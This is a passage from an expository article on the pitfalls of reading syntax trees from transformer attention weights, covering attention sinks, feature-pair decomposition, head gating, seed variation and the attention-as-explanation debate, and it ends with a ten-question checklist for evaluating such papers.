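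Deleting the sink and rescaling the other weights can make a head that is almost switched off appear to have a clear preference. For example, a row of (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) becomes (0.75, 0.25). The weighted lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this because small contributions stay small. In a gated model, the tester also has to multiply these lengths by the gate. The gates of Qiu and colleagues averaged about 0.12, so a head there can have a sharp, tree-shaped pattern and still output very little.

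Some attention sinks carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. The first kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The second had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same update to every token. Setting the sink's value vector to zero had little effect for the first kind but changed the model's final vectors for the second. The same test would work on text. In a model that reads in both directions, a sink of the second kind could carry information between phrases without following the tree.

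### Treating a deep-layer token as its word

Because the residual stream accumulates information, a late-layer head that attends to *apples* may be reading something other than that word. Attention rollout gives a rough estimate of how much of the original word remains at a position. If a token never attends to itself, its own word's share halves in each layer and is 1/64 after six. The real share may be much larger, because rollout ignores the lengths of the vectors. Still, a late-layer link between two positions isn't necessarily a link between the two words.

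*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, that often attends between tokens that seem unrelated. In a text about a trip to Zambia, at *Ivory* in *Ivory Coast*, the head gave 0.87 of its attention to the *a* in *we've had a real laugh*. An earlier head had attended from this *a* to *chikumbuso*, the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia at the position of *a*. When the researchers replaced *Ivory Coast* with *Zambia*, the weight on *a* fell to 0.08. When they substituted the 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

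A link that looks sensible can mislead a tester more easily than a strange link to an article or a comma, which at least looks suspicious. For example, if a late head attends from *delicious* to *apples*, a tester may record a predicate-subject link when the head is actually reading information about *red* or the previous sentence from the *apples* position.

To check whether the head reads more than the word *apples*, the tester can keep that word and change the words around it. If replacing *red* with *green* changes the attention weight or the vector that the head moves, the head is reading more than *apples*. Patching the keys and the values at that position separately then shows whether the extra information affects the attention weight or the vector. Analyzing only the first few layers would reduce the problem but leave out the layers where larger phrases are likely to form.

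### Leaving out the feed-forward layers

Attention can bring the parts of a phrase together without determining what the model computes from them. In the Boolean evaluator described earlier, the attention pattern is the same for (1 or 0) and (1 and 0), but the feed-forward lookup table maps the first to 1 and the second to 0.

The 65-to-35 split between feed-forward parts and attention, mentioned earlier, comes from a model with 8 billion parameters. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* set the output of one component at a time to zero, measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell, and added up the drops. It tested only single transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. The last third of the layers accounted for 38 percent of the total drop.

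The split is only approximate. The test removes a layer's whole feed-forward part but only one attention head at a time, so if several heads do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect and the sum of the heads' effects understates attention's share. Zeroing a component also gives later layers inputs unlike any in training. And the feed-forward parts can process only what attention has delivered, so the model couldn't do without attention even if its share were much smaller than 35 percent.

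This error is likely when two inputs have nearly the same attention patterns but different correct answers. The tester can run the model on one input with the attention weights recorded on the other. If the answer doesn't change, the difference between the two answers comes from the contents of the vectors and how the model processes them. Swapping the feed-forward outputs between the two runs, one layer at a time, can then show where the model combines the parts.

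### Knowing where a head looks but not why

A head that reliably links objects to their verbs might be responding to grammar, meaning or distance. Its attention weights can't show which, because they contain only the result of comparing queries with keys.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break this comparison into parts. They describe each token's vector as a sum of features, directions that tend to be active for one recognizable idea, such as "first name". A separate network, trained on the model's internal vectors, finds the features. The attention score before the softmax then splits into a sum over pairs of features:

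score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the attending token and bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the attended token. The features' directions are uᵢ and vⱼ, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The full formula also has terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features don't capture.

For example, a prompt mentions *Aunt Mary Sue* and later breaks off after *Aunt Mary*. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with *Sue*. Kamath and colleagues found that two pairs of features contribute independently to the attention from the second *Mary* to *Sue*. With invented numbers, the contributions might be:

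| Feature at the second *Mary* | With "token after Mary" at *Sue* | With "name of an aunt or uncle" at *Sue* |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Matching pairs contribute 4.5 of the total score of 4.8. To test this kind of account, the researchers used a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at *Sally*, but only from the score calculation in selected heads. The model stopped repeating *Sally* and produced common aunts' names instead. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads, and they suspect this is because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

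Another of their examples shows how a tester could mistake a comparison of facts for grammar. When the model has to say whether the colour of a banana is yellow, certain heads attend from *yellow* to *banana*. These words are two links apart in the dependency tree, so someone who saw only this prompt might conclude that the heads follow a two-link path. But if the prompt says *red* instead, a different set of heads attends to *banana*, even though the grammar is the same. The first set responds when the colour fits the fruit and the second when it doesn't.

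A simple check that doesn't require features is to keep a sentence's structure, replace its words, and see whether the same head makes the same link. Changing the distance between the linked words as well would rule out a head that responds to position.

The decomposition explains the score between two tokens, but the attention weight also depends on all the other tokens' scores. A token with a high score gets little weight if another token's score is much higher. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing features mattered.

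### Naming a head too quickly

Feature pairs explain a head's attention on one prompt at a time. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, which collects examples of a head's attention across a broad sample of text and can calculate the feature pairs behind any link. The main lesson from using it is that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its general behaviour.

One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was known to attend from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. On a broader sample, it also attended between pieces of split words, such as from *ability* to *interpret* in *interpretability*, and between pieces of years, such as from *776* to *1* in *1776*. It attended strongly only for years up to 1986, so even "years from 1000 to 1999" was too broad a description.

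The head that attended to *a* in the Zambia example shows that a near-perfect test score can mislead too. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. But in ordinary text, many of the head's links didn't clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

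Studies of syntactic heads often measure how many grammatical links a head finds but not what else it does. A head could find 87 of 100 links between objects and verbs while making 900 other strong links. The label "object head" would then describe less than a tenth of its strong links. The check is to take a random sample of the head's strongest links in ordinary text and count how many fit the label.

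A head can also match syntax without the model needing that head. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to test all of a model's heads together. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, multiplies each head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, and tunes the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task. It does this once with a slight pressure towards 1, giving the gates G⁺, and once with a slight pressure towards 0, giving G⁻. If a head doesn't matter for the task, its gate moves towards 1 in G⁺ and towards 0 in G⁻.

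| Example head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Helping score: G⁻ | Interfering score: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevance score: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Interferes | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Irrelevant | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The numbers in the table are invented. In four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters tested on real syntax tasks, 63.0 percent of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, and only 25.6 percent had a helping score that high.

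However, whether a head counted as helping depended heavily on the fit. Nam and colleagues tuned the gates ten times for each model. Depending on the model, 67.9 to 72.8 percent of heads helped in at least one fit, but only 0.7 to 1.5 percent helped in all ten. Many different sets of heads are apparently enough for these tasks, so a head that looks irrelevant in one fit may be essential when other heads are switched off. On mathematics, by contrast, 18.3 to 38.3 percent of heads helped in every fit.

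Removing one syntactic head and finding no effect proves little about a tree claim. A tester should fit the gates several times and remove groups of matching heads together. Even a head that always helps may do so for reasons other than syntax, since gating shows that a head matters but not what it computes.

### Generalizing from one training run

Wen and colleagues showed with their bracket models that equally accurate models can have very different attention patterns when only their random starting points differ. Small changes in the training recipe can have the same effect in large models. Sun and colleagues trained one model to predict every token in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and another to predict only those from position 1,024 onwards. Both reached a perplexity of 10.1, but their sink ratios were 46.0 and 13.0 percent. Changing the type of feed-forward layer also left perplexity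 at 10.1 while raising the sink ratio from 46.0 to 69.3 percent. Sun and colleagues compared sinks, not trees, but anyone reading structure from the raw weights would have started from quite different patterns.

The ten "seeds" reported in a paper may be ten runs of the analysis on the same model rather than ten separately trained models. Nam and colleagues, for example, used different seeds to fit the gates but kept the models fixed. This tests how stable the analysis is, but not whether a newly trained model would develop similar heads.

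A handful of training runs also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If five runs out of five show a tree, up to 45 percent of all runs could be exceptions at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. With ten out of ten, the limit is 26 percent. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model even twice, so claims about such models should usually be limited to the model tested. Repeating the test on models from other developers is useful, but it doesn't separate the effect of the random start from the effects of data and design.

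### The dispute over attention as explanation

Several of these errors go back to a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of each word's importance. For many inputs, some very different sets of weights also gave almost the same prediction.

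Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that adjusting attention weights separately for each input doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce the adjusted weights. They trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible, and in some cases this worked. But when they gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately, the original weights were more useful than the alternatives. On some datasets, fixed equal weights did about as well as learned ones, so learned attention could explain little of the models' performance there.

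Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model. Grammatical trees are especially plausible to anyone who knows some linguistics, which is a good reason to ask for evidence that they are also faithful.

Different attention weights can give the same prediction, so a tree in the attention pattern may not be necessary for the model's answer, and the lack of one doesn't show that the model ignores structure. This finding matters more for tree claims than the weak agreement between attention and word importance does, because tree claims are about the routes that information takes, not about which words decided the output.

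Neither set of results applies directly to transformers. In the 2019 networks, recurrent layers mixed information between words before attention was applied, so changing the attention weights left that mixing intact. In a transformer, information moves between words only through attention. The bracket models with uniform attention are therefore better evidence that a transformer can compute nested structure without that structure appearing in its attention weights.

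Attention patterns contain some information about a model's behaviour. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used them to predict whether a model would complete a piece of code correctly, with 55 to 70 percent accuracy depending on the task. But a pattern can help predict success without causing it.

Showing that a model relies on a tree requires the deletion tests described earlier. Kadem and Zheng warn that such tests assume components work independently, so deleting a link in one head will look harmless if another head also carries it.

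### A checklist for judging a paper

These questions apply to any paper that claims to find tree structure in attention. A reader can answer the first three from the methods section alone, while the others depend on which experiments the researchers ran.

1. **Claim and tree.** Does the paper specify whether the claim is about function or about routes, and which tree it tested?
2. **Baselines.** Does the extracted tree beat right-branching trees or chains of neighbours, and trees from an untrained model?
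3. **Selection.** Did the researchers choose the heads and layers on different data from the data they report?
4. **Influence.** Did they account for value vectors, sinks and any gates, or did they use raw weights?
5. **Token contents.** For links in later layers, did they check what the attended position held besides its own word?
6. **Reason for the link.** Does the head make the same link when the words or the distance change but the grammar doesn't?
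7. **Ordinary text.** How much of the head's strong attention fits its label outside the test sentences?
8. **Use.** Does deleting the tree's links in every head hurt more than deleting the same number of other links over similar distances?
9. **Function.** If the paper claims that the model computes along the tree, did the researchers test phrase vectors or swap them between inputs?
10. **Training runs.** How many separately trained models show the result, and do the reported seeds refer to training or only to the analysis?
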